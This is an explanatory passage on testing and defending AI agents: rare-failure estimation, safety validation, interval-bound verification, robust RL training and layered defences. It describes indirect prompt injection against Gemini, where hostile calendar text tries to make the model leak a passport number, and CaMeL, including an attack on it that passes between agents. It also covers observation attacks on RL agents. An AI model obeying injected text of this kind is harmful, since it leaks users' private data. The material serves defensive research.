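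Real predictors give a graded risk rather than a list of bad starts. Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f$ is the true failure probability. A start that is 100 times as likely to cause a failure then gets 10 times as many runs, relative to its ordinary frequency. The program can sample from $q$ by drawing ordinary starts and keeping each one with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, using the predictor's estimate of $f$. This takes little compute because rejecting a start requires running only the predictor.

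An estimate counted as good if it came within a factor of three of the true rate. To achieve this 95% of the time, the weighted method needed 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because a search needs to find only one bad start, while an estimate has to account for every kind of start that contributes to the total.

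### An estimate that looks better than it is

The weighted method is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far too low. In the example, the predictor might recognise only half of the bad starts, with the recognised half making up 0.5% of all starts. The tester spends 99% of the episodes on these recognised starts and 1% on a random sample of the rest. Out of 100,000 episodes, about 99 will end in failure, and their weights give an estimate of about 0.000005, half the true rate.

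Only about five of the 100,000 episodes will begin from the bad starts that the predictor missed, and about 0.5% of such tests will include a failure from one of those starts. That failure has such a large weight that it raises the estimate to about 0.001, a hundred times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average over many tests, but in 199 out of 200 the tester sees a steady estimate, based on 99 failures, that is half the true rate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), a paper on simulating rare events, warns more generally that some methods for speeding up such tests can dangerously underestimate a rare event's probability without any sign of the error.

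In the DeepMind experiments, the estimates did not vary wildly, as they would have if the method had badly neglected some kind of failure. The researchers could establish this because they had measured the true failure rates separately, using 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. A developer who can run only 15,000 episodes has no such reference.

One safeguard is to train the predictor on weaker agents, since it then tends to overestimate risk and keeps more starts in the test. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a network that compares each start with the 32 most similar ones in its records and raises the predicted risk when none of them is close. They also suggest running random tests in parallel and relying on those if they produce several failures. The tester then needs at most about twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

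### Choosing among saved agents

Developers can also use failure rates to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training, and tried to pick the most reliable. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, which left no way to rank them. The guided method soon found failures in the weaker ones. The agent chosen with it failed less than a third as often as one chosen by random testing.

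To check their choice of version, the researchers ran each one for another 160,000 random episodes, 8 million in all, which took 231 days of processor time. The runs also showed that reliability did not rise steadily during training. The last version was not especially robust, so picking it would have been worse than testing them all. Reliability was uneven because falls had become too rare to guide the training, whereas Quick and colleagues' wind-farm controllers sometimes got worse while adapting to new attackers.

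Uesato and colleagues call this selection an extremely naive form of adversarial training. It uses adversarial testing to produce a more reliable agent, but no agent learns from the failures found, so the result can be no better than the best of the 50. They also note that one could train on the failures, as image researchers did, but they did not try this themselves.

### Mazes that defeat a good navigator

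The same group tried a second kind of search on agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view and matched human performance on average. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for maze layouts in which these agents did badly. They found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, in which the agents failed to reach the goal.

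*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes both DeepMind searches and presents adversarial testing as one of three methods, alongside robust training and formal proof. One search learns to predict failures, as with the humanoid. The other looks directly for the situation with the lowest expected reward, using only the agent's results, not gradients. It therefore needs no record of earlier failures, but it must run the agent repeatedly to score each candidate.

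Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure. Kohli and colleagues report that the mazes that caused failures remained hard for the agents even with many walls removed, which left layouts simpler than the original. A person looking at such a maze would have no reason to expect trouble. This is a problem for developers who write test cases by hand, because the natural way to make a test harder is to add complications.

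The failures also carried over between agents, even those with significantly different architectures. This suggests that the cause lay partly in something the agents shared, such as their training mazes, rather than in an accident of one network's weights. It also makes the assumption behind the failure predictor more plausible, since two versions of one agent have more in common than two agents with different designs. However, training a new network in the same way may not remove such a fault.

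The workshop abstract of the maze study gives no results for agents retrained on the failed mazes, only the hope that discovering such failures automatically will help researchers build more robust agents. Everett, Cobb and colleagues (*Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2019) trained new agents for a simple racing game, using only tracks where crashes were likely. The crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04, but the new agents drove more slowly and earned 5% less reward. This is encouraging evidence, though from a different task. Everett and colleagues did not report a new search for tracks where the new agents fail, so it is unknown how badly those agents did on their own worst tracks.

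### Black-box safety validation

Engineers who test aircraft and cars had been working on similar problems under the name "safety validation". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) brought together many of their methods. In the survey, "black box" also includes systems that the tester can inspect but cannot usefully analyse, such as a network with millions of known weights.

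These testers begin with a specification, often written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Corso and colleagues give an example for aircraft:

$$\Box\,\neg\,(d_h<500\ \wedge\ d_v<100)$$

It requires that two aircraft never ($\Box\,\neg$) be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally ($d_h$) and ($\wedge$) less than 100 feet apart vertically ($d_v$). A computer can check any simulated flight against this rule, and one flight that breaks it proves a violation.

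A tester can also use the rule to score flights that do not break it. Suppose all aircraft fly at the same height, and in one simulation they pass 5,000 feet apart and in another 600. Both flights are safe, but the second is much closer to a violation, so a search can start from it and vary it. The humanoid experiments recorded only whether the agent fell. Uesato and colleagues said that classical methods for rare events would not work well on such a yes-or-no signal, so they used the failures of weaker agents instead. With a good measure of closeness, the tester may not need weaker agents. Such a measure is hard to find, though, because a score that combines several quantities can jump abruptly or depend mostly on whichever quantity has the largest numbers.

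The survey also deals with disturbances that continue throughout an episode. If a tester can choose among 10 disturbances at each of 50 steps, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences, far too many to try. Many of the sequences that cause a crash are also wildly improbable. To find the most probable failure, the tester looks for

$$\max_{x_1,\ldots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{subject to a failure}$$

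where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state at that step and $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of that disturbance in ordinary use. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum over steps. An episode's return is also a sum over steps, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

Adaptive stress testing, which several of the survey's authors helped to develop, searches for the most probable failures. The attacker is a learning agent that chooses a disturbance at each step. It receives a reward if the system fails, and a penalty at every step that is larger for less probable disturbances. If the episode ends safely, it receives a further penalty based on how far the system was from failure, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian. A crash that takes one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 100 therefore scores better than a crash that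 takes five disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each, because the second sequence has a probability of only 1 in 100,000.

Pinto and colleagues also trained their attacker with reinforcement learning, but they put a fixed limit on its force and trained its opponent as well. Adaptive stress testing keeps the system under test fixed and restrains the attacker by penalizing improbable disturbances. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (2021) cites applications of the method to autonomous vehicles and to the trajectory predictions of aircraft flight management systems.

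It makes sense to fix the most probable failure first, but that failure may account for little of the total risk. If one sequence has a 1 in a million chance of causing a crash, and 1,000 others each have a 1 in 2 million chance, the others together are 500 times as dangerous. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) therefore focuses on estimating the failure probability, and argues that doing this well also yields examples of failure and the most probable failure.

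All of these probabilities depend on $p$, the model of what happens in ordinary use, which testers build from data or expert judgement. In driving, records of real traffic can supply much of it. For agents that read untrusted text, $p$ is much harder to estimate. OpenAI's automated attacker of 2025 and the *ASEval* tests of 2026 both expose failures, but testers cannot use importance weights to convert the results into a failure rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often each hostile message would arrive, and attackers would send more of whichever messages worked.

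## The case for using several methods, from 2019

Uesato and colleagues' search usually made their humanoid agent fall within a few dozen episodes. If it had found no falls, the researchers could not have told whether the agent was safe or the search had missed its failures. In March 2019, Kohli and colleagues argued that developers need adversarial testing, training for robustness, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network meets a specification.

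A failure found in testing proves that the agent has a fault, but finding no failures doesn't prove that it has none. Kohli and colleagues warn that testing often makes a system look more reliable than it is. Many models that seemed robust against weak attacks got almost nothing right under stronger ones. Training can remove faults, but it doesn't show that none remain. A proof covers every input in its specification, including untested ones, but no others. For example, a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same under any pixel change of up to 0.1 does not cover a change of 0.11 or a rotated picture.

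### Lower and upper bounds

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot explain that testing gives a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure, while security requires an upper bound. A tester who finds $n$ such inputs knows that at least $n$ exist, but not how many more there are.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 pictures and a threat model that limits how much an attacker may change each one. Attacks succeed on 30 pictures, and a verifier proves that no allowed attack can succeed on 900 others. The remaining 70 are undecided, so allowed attacks could break between 3% and 10% of the pictures. A better attack may raise the lower figure, and a better verifier may reduce the upper one. Without the verifier, the range would be 3% to 100%.

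Even a thorough attack can miss a failure. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They attacked a picture of an eight with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error. After 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the network still classified the picture as an eight. An exhaustive search under the same limit on pixel changes found a version that the network classified as a two.

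### Interval bound propagation by hand

There are too many allowed inputs for a verifier to try them all, so interval bound propagation calculates the range of values that each part of the network could produce.

For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If an attacker can set x anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, then 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the output lies between 0 and 0.2. If the specification requires the output to stay below 0.5, this calculation proves that it does for every allowed x.

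For a whole layer, the program stores the midpoint $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each range and updates them by

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

Here $W$ contains the layer's weights, $b$ its constants, and $|W|$ the absolute values of the weights. In the example, $\mu=0.5$ and $r=0.1$, so $\mu'=0$ and $r'=0.2$. A negative weight swaps the two ends of a range but scales its width as much as a positive weight of the same size, so the sign does not affect $r'$. The program then applies ReLU to both ends and moves on to the next layer.

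At the last layer, the program has a lowest and highest possible score for each answer. If the correct answer's lowest score is above every other answer's highest, no allowed change can make the network answer incorrectly. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. From 2020, researchers applied similar bounds to policies, with actions in place of answers.

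The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. Interval bound propagation treats the two neurons as unrelated, so it calculates a range from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the specification requires an output below 0.1, the network meets it, but the method cannot prove that it does. Kohli and colleagues describe a related verification method as "sound but incomplete", meaning that everything it proves is true but it cannot prove every true statement.

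Splitting the input range into quarters gives tighter bounds. When x is between 0.4 and 0.45, the same calculation gives a range from −0.05 to 0.05, and each of the other three quarters gives the same result. Together, the four calculations prove what a single calculation over the whole range could not. However, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 cases, and halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture produces $2^{3072}$.

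Another remedy is to bound each neuron by linear functions of the input, so that x − x cancels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verification programs combine such bounds with splitting.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Interval bounds are often useless on an ordinary network, but Gowal and colleagues showed that training can make them tight. Their training loss is

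$$L=\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $z$ contains the network's actual scores and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The scores in $\hat z$ are the worst that the intervals allow, with the correct answer at its lowest and every other answer at its highest. The number $\kappa$ starts at 1, so the network first learns the ordinary task, and then falls to ½. The permitted pixel change also starts at zero and grows slowly.

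Unlike adversarial training, training on interval bounds does not rely on any particular attack. The table compares the two methods on handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, and on small photographs from ImageNet, with changes of up to 1/255.

| Pictures | Training | Error, no attack | Error under attack | Proven maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Adversarial | 0.59% | 1.34% | none |
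| Digits | Interval bounds | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| Photographs | Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | none |
| Photographs | Interval bounds | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

On digits, the worst-case error of the network trained on interval bounds is between 2.11% and 2.23%. The adversarially trained network did better against the attack and may be more robust, but the researchers could not prove a useful limit on its error. The choice of method is harder for photographs. The network's error there is guaranteed to be at most 93.87%, which is better than the 99.9% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories, but it is wrong 84% of the time even without an attack.

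For digits, the researchers calculated the proven maximum with a slower, exact solver. The intervals alone gave 2.92%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, where the intervals gave a maximum of 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98% at a pixel limit of 2/255.

### Objections to relying on proofs

The most common objection is that proofs scale poorly. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winning program solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but those in the vision transformer benchmark, which share their basic design with language models, had at most 76,000. Even networks trained to be verifiable can be slow to check. Ladner and colleagues describe one image classifier for which a leading verifier proved 60.28% of test pictures safe and reached its limit of 1,000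 seconds per picture on another 14.33%, so the classifier's worst-case error could be anywhere from about 25% to 40%.

Some of the competition's problems involve control. In one set, small networks output turning advice to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which makes splitting practical. In another set, verifiers must prove safety properties over all the states of simple control systems with two to six state variables. These proofs must account for both the policy and the system's equations of motion.

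Verification programs can also contain bugs. The competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed program and one from the winner. Its organisers therefore include problems with known answers, some with counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks rarely find them. A longer-term aim is to require each program to output a proof that others can check. Such proofs may become more important as AI writes more of this software. Two researchers built the second-placed program in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

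A larger objection is that many goals have no formal specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) gives the example of a car component that distinguishes people from other objects. Nobody can define mathematically exactly which arrays of pixels show a person. Researchers usually verify that the component's output stays the same for pictures close to a particular one, but Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list all the pictures that need this guarantee. The size of the neighbourhood around each picture is also somewhat arbitrary.

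The problem is clear in a competition benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. The benchmark's designers rewrote each sentence in many ways, converted every version to a list of 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. A verifier can prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box, but a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside it.

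### Proving something about the whole system

Seshia and colleagues reply that developers can often specify what the whole system must do without specifying its learned parts. "Keep at least this distance from every object" is a precise rule for a car that doesn't require defining a person. To prove that the car follows the rule, however, the developer needs a model of the car's surroundings. A model that allows almost anything produces many false alarms, while a narrow one may leave out something that happens. Seshia and colleagues suggest that the car check while driving whether the proof's assumptions still hold.

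*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) takes a similar approach, proposing a guarantee with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be probabilistic. Even a correct proof doesn't cover conditions the model leaves out, so a car verified in a model without ice could still slide into a wall.

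Developers can also verify the ordinary software around a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that existing methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave, but that formal verification could prove that AI-written code, or measures to contain AI, meet precise specifications. Such proofs used to require a lot of expert work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that coding agents will reduce this work, perhaps enough to make verification practical at scale, but says that proofs cannot remove every risk.

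This is the more promising route for agents built on language models. Nobody can currently prove that such a model will ignore every hostile email, but a developer may be able to prove that the program around it will not let an email trigger a payment.

### Training and a warning in Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, combined adversarial training with a safeguard outside the model. In one of their tests, a user who has already mentioned a passport number asks Gemini, Google's language model, to summarise a calendar event in which an attacker has written hostile text. The attack succeeds if Gemini copies the passport number into the event's description, where the attacker can read it.

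The attacker does not know the number or the rest of the conversation, so one text has to work in many conversations. The researchers used automated attackers to search for such texts and tested the best ones on new conversations. The attack success rates below are the share of these new conversations in which the best text worked. Producing an effective text against an early test version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences cost less than $10.

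To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers wrote varied conversations involving different tools and private information. Automated attackers then added texts that fooled the model. To get a safe response to each successful attack, the researchers explicitly warned the model about private information, and they discarded any response that still followed the attacker. They trained Gemini on the remaining examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar test showed whether the training carried over to a tool it hadn't included.

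After the training, the success rate of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts. The researchers then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, and the results varied by method. The strongest method, TAP, searches for effective wordings in ordinary language. It succeeded in 53.6% of email conversations, down from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0, and in 94.6% of calendar conversations, down from 100%. The success rate of another method, which builds attacks from random-looking strings, fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar test.

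The outside safeguard was a warning to the model not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text. The table shows its effect on TAP in the calendar test.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, without the training | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, with the training | 94.6% | 6.2% |

Most of the protection in this test came from a few sentences added to the prompt. Switching to an adversarially trained model reduced the remaining successful attacks by just over 40%, but Gemini 2.5 was also newer and more capable, so the training may not account for all of that reduction. With a 6.2% success rate, an attacker who reached 1,000 such conversations would still get about 62 passport numbers.

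The warning also has a drawback, since a user may want the agent to give private information to someone they trust. Shi and colleagues add that it probably works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra action, than against attacks with several steps. Training and testing used the same attack methods, so the results do not show how the model would handle a new one. For these reasons, Shi and colleagues consider adversarial training necessary but not sufficient and recommend defences at every level of the system.

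### CaMeL

One of the defences they recommend is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It restricts what can happen if hostile text fools a language model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

CaMeL uses two language models. Suppose a user asks it to send Julie a summary of some meeting notes. A privileged model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a program to fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the result to Julie. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check every tool call against security rules.

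If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model may treat it as genuine. The email still won't be sent, because the program has no step for emailing a stranger and the notes cannot add one. This holds however the attack is worded, so the defence does not depend on training the model on similar attacks.

The guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, but hostile text in the notes could still make the quarantined model write a false summary. If the program contains a choice, such as paying an invoice only if it is due, false data can also influence which option the agent takes. Security rules can block some of these attacks, for instance by forbidding the agent to send private data to people who are not allowed to read it.

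Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five language models, in teams where one agent gives tasks to others. They ran 949 attack cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so stronger ones might still have succeeded against GPT-5.5.

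CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, the share completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This is partly because the privileged model must plan everything before seeing any results. The program could use a tool's output only if the researchers had described its format in advance.

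All the attacks that still succeeded involved hostile text passing from one agent to another. For example, a coordinating agent got data on job applicants from a database agent and summarized it in its instructions to a messaging agent. The database contained a hostile instruction, which reached the messaging agent as part of what looked like a request from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model then wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

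Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such team has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. They fixed it by sending instructions and data separately and using software to reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. After this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, and task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

The software that enforces the rules also needs checking. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python and some features of the language make it hard to prove where information can flow. It proposes a simpler language designed for security.

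### Combining filters for a driving agent

Researchers have also combined defences for more traditional reinforcement learning agents. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) protected a simulated driving agent without retraining it. They attacked its observations with the fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues used on Atari agents in 2017.

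Three filters process each observation. The first adds a little random noise, which may disrupt the attacker's pattern. The second is an autoencoder, a small network trained on normal observations, which estimates what the agent would have seen without the attack. The third keeps only the main patterns found in normal data. The agent acts on the average of the three results.

| Conditions | Highway reward | Highway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
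|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, best result from any single filter | 7.15 | 0.24 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three filters | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The combined filters did far better than any single filter, especially when the car was merging into traffic. Mohan and colleagues suggest that each filter makes different mistakes and that the others compensate. That is plausible because averaging cancels errors in different directions, but they did not test the explanation directly.

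They also tested only one simple attack, and the attacker calculated its changes without accounting for the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could include the autoencoder and the third filter in the calculation and average over the random noise. The Gemini results show how misleading a test can be when the attack doesn't adapt to the defense, so the figures are weak evidence of how the driving agent would fare against a determined opponent.

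### When layers miss the same attacks

The argument for layers of defence is often a simple multiplication. If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks, and an attack must get past both, then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% will succeed. This is true only if the misses are independent. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

The last term is the share of attacks missed by the first layer that the second also misses. If the first layer misses 10% of attacks and this share is also 10%, the two layers together miss 1% of attacks. If the share is 50%, they miss 5%. If it is 100%, the second layer adds no protection and they miss 10%.

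Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the example to ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one of 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if the layers always fail together. Dung and Mai also compare seven ways of making AI systems safe and tentatively conclude that many share the same weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how correlated the failures are.

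Two layers can miss the same attacks even when they have no direct connection. Suppose one attack in ten uses an unusual language that both layers handle badly. Each layer misses 82% of those attacks and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. If the layers' misses are independent within each group, both layers miss about 67% of the unusual attacks and 0.04% of the others. Together they miss 6.8% of all attacks, nearly seven times the 1% that comes from multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who discovers the weakness will use only the unusual language and will succeed about 67% of the time.

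A weaker layer can be more useful than a stronger one if it fails on different attacks. If a developer already has a layer that misses 10% of attacks, adding another that misses the same 10% leaves the total at 10%. Adding one that misses 30% independently of the first reduces the total to 3%. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour methods whose failures differ from those of existing methods, even if the new methods fail more often.

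The two layers in the Gemini study may not be independent, because the researchers used the warning to produce the safe responses on which Gemini trained. An attack that defeated the warning may have left no safe response to learn from. Attacks succeeded against both layers together 6.2% of the time, less than the 0.946 × 0.108 = 10.2% expected if the layers were independent. However, the 10.8% for the warning alone came from an older model, so the difference does not show that the layers complement each other. Measuring the overlap would require running the same attacks on the same model with each defence separately and then with both.

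There is better reason to expect CaMeL and adversarial training to fail in different cases. CaMeL can block an unauthorised action even when hostile text has completely fooled the quarantined model. It cannot stop that model from writing a false summary, but adversarial training might. CaMeL's guarantee does not cover the accuracy of summaries, so testing is needed to establish whether training prevents false ones often enough.

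## Defences for agents with corrupted observations, from 2020

Mohan and colleagues filtered a driving agent's inputs but left its policy unchanged. Other researchers train the policy itself to keep working when an attacker falsifies its observations. They have produced a series of these defences since 2020, several of which appeared strong until researchers tested them with better attacks.

### The state-adversarial decision process

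Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its usual definition. At each step the environment is in a true state $s$, and the attacker shows the agent a false observation $\nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$ of allowed ones. The agent chooses its action using the false observation, but the next state depends on the true state and that action. They call this a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's environment, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

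Their example is a car that plans its route from GPS readings. A false reading doesn't move the car, but it may cause the car to drive into a wall. In Pinto and colleagues' game, by contrast, the attacker pushed the robot and both sides saw the true state.

In the robot experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation in which all sensor readings, after normalisation to a common scale, are within $\epsilon$ of their true values. $\epsilon$ is usually 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

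### Finding the best attack on a fixed policy

Suppose the policy $\pi$ no longer changes. The lowest expected return that an attacker can force from state $s$ onwards satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

For each allowed observation $\hat s$, the sum runs over the actions $a$ that the agent might take in response. Each action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a next state $s'$, from which the attacker again minimises the agent's return. The attacker picks the $\hat s$ with the lowest total.

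The equation for an ordinary agent's best policy has the same form, with a maximum over actions instead of a minimum over false observations. Finding the best attack is therefore a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a false observation as its action, and receives the reward $-r$. The fixed policy is part of the attacker's environment, so any standard algorithm can train the attacker, even without access to the policy's weights.

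Earlier attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, computed each false observation separately, so they could disrupt the agent's current action but could not plan ahead. A trained attacker can leave the agent unharmed at one step if doing so brings it closer to a state where it will fail.

Finding the best policy is harder. Suppose the correct move is left in one room and right in another, and the attacker always reports the wrong room. An agent that trusts its observation is wrong every time, while one that tosses a coin is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that a random policy can do better than any deterministic one, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process. They also proved that, at least among policies that use only the current observation, there may be none that is best in every state.

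### Smoothing the policy

Their defence, from March 2020, makes the policy respond similarly to similar observations. It rests on a bound on how much return an attacker can take away:

$$V_{\text{clean}}(s)-V_{\text{attack}}(s)\ \leq\ 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward possible in one step. $D$ is the most that an allowed false observation can shift the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change).

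The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$. Discounted returns always lie between −100 and 100 times $R_{\max}$, so no attack could ever cost more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound says something new only if $D$ stays below about 1%. It does give a reason to make $D$ small, however, and the training objective does this with a penalty:

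$$L=L_{\text{ordinary}}+\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\text{distance}\big(\pi(s),\pi(\hat s)\big)$$

For PPO, the distance is the squared difference between the average actions, scaled by the policy's randomness. For agents that choose among a few discrete actions, the penalty keeps the best action's score above the others. The program either searches for the maximum with noisy gradient steps or calculates an upper bound on it, using methods like those used in verification programs. Both approaches take extra computation but no extra episodes.

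Zhang and colleagues also tried attacking the agent's observations during training. On Hopper, a PPO agent attacked on half of its training steps had a return of 174 even without an attack at test time, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. An agent trained with the smoothing penalty had a return of 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 733 for ordinary PPO under the strongest attack.

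On the Atari game Pong, a smoothed agent kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, but the verifier could not prove that even one of its actions was safe from change. The attack may have been too weak or the verifier's bounds too loose, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

The method assumes that small changes in action do little harm. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how this assumption can fail with an example of two routes home, one of which passes beside a bomb. On that route, an attack changes a smooth policy's action only slightly, but that is enough to hit the bomb, so a robust agent should take the other route.

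### Training on output bounds

RADIAL, the method of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, appeared in August 2020. It uses interval bound propagation to calculate how far an attack could move the network's outputs, and trains on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. For an agent that estimates a value $Q$ for each action, the adversarial loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_y\big(Q(a)-Q(y)\big)\,\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(y)-\underline Q(a)+\eta\big)$$

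where $a$ is the action taken, $y$ runs over the actions with lower values, and bars above and below mark the highest and lowest values an attack could produce. The safety margin $\eta$ is half of $Q(a)-Q(y)$.

Suppose the agent's chosen action is worth 10, and an attack could make it look like anything from 8 to 12. An alternative worth 6 could look like anything from 4 to 9. The two ranges overlap by 1, the margin is 2 and the difference in value is 4, so the penalty is 4 × (1 + 2) = 12. Another alternative is worth 9.8 and could look as good as 11.5. Its range overlaps more, but choosing it by mistake would lose only 0.2 in value, so its penalty is 0.2 × (3.5 + 0.1) = 0.72. The smoothing penalty is not reduced for such harmless mistakes.

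For PPO, the loss uses the lowest probability an attack could give to each action that turned out better than expected, and the highest it could give to each action that turned out worse. Neither version needs extra episodes. RADIAL's designers report that training takes 2 to 10 times less computation than with smoothing. The method relies on reasonably tight interval bounds and, like smoothing, treats each step separately.

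The bounds also provide a quick test called Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At every step, the tester calculates which actions an attack might cause and makes the agent take the one the agent rates lowest. The resulting estimate of the worst-case reward could be too low, because the bounds may include actions that no allowed observation would cause, or too high, because the action rated lowest now may not lead to the worst outcome later.

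### Training with a learned attacker

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train the attacker, as the 2020 theory suggested. Their attacker is a neural network that outputs a change to the observation, and the program trims this change to fit within the limit.

The learned attacker did more damage than earlier attacks. On HalfCheetah, the best earlier attack reduced an ordinary PPO agent's return to 489, while the learned attacker made the agent run backwards, with a return of −660. A smoothed Walker2d agent's return was at least 3,668 under five earlier attacks but fell to 2,908 under the learned one.

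An experiment in a small grid world showed that agents can be vulnerable even without neural networks. The agent stored its policy in an exact table, and the attacker could only report a square next to the true one, yet the agent was repeatedly led into a trap. A policy that remembered earlier observations avoided nearly all of the damage, because a sequence of reports reveals more about the agent's true position than any single report.

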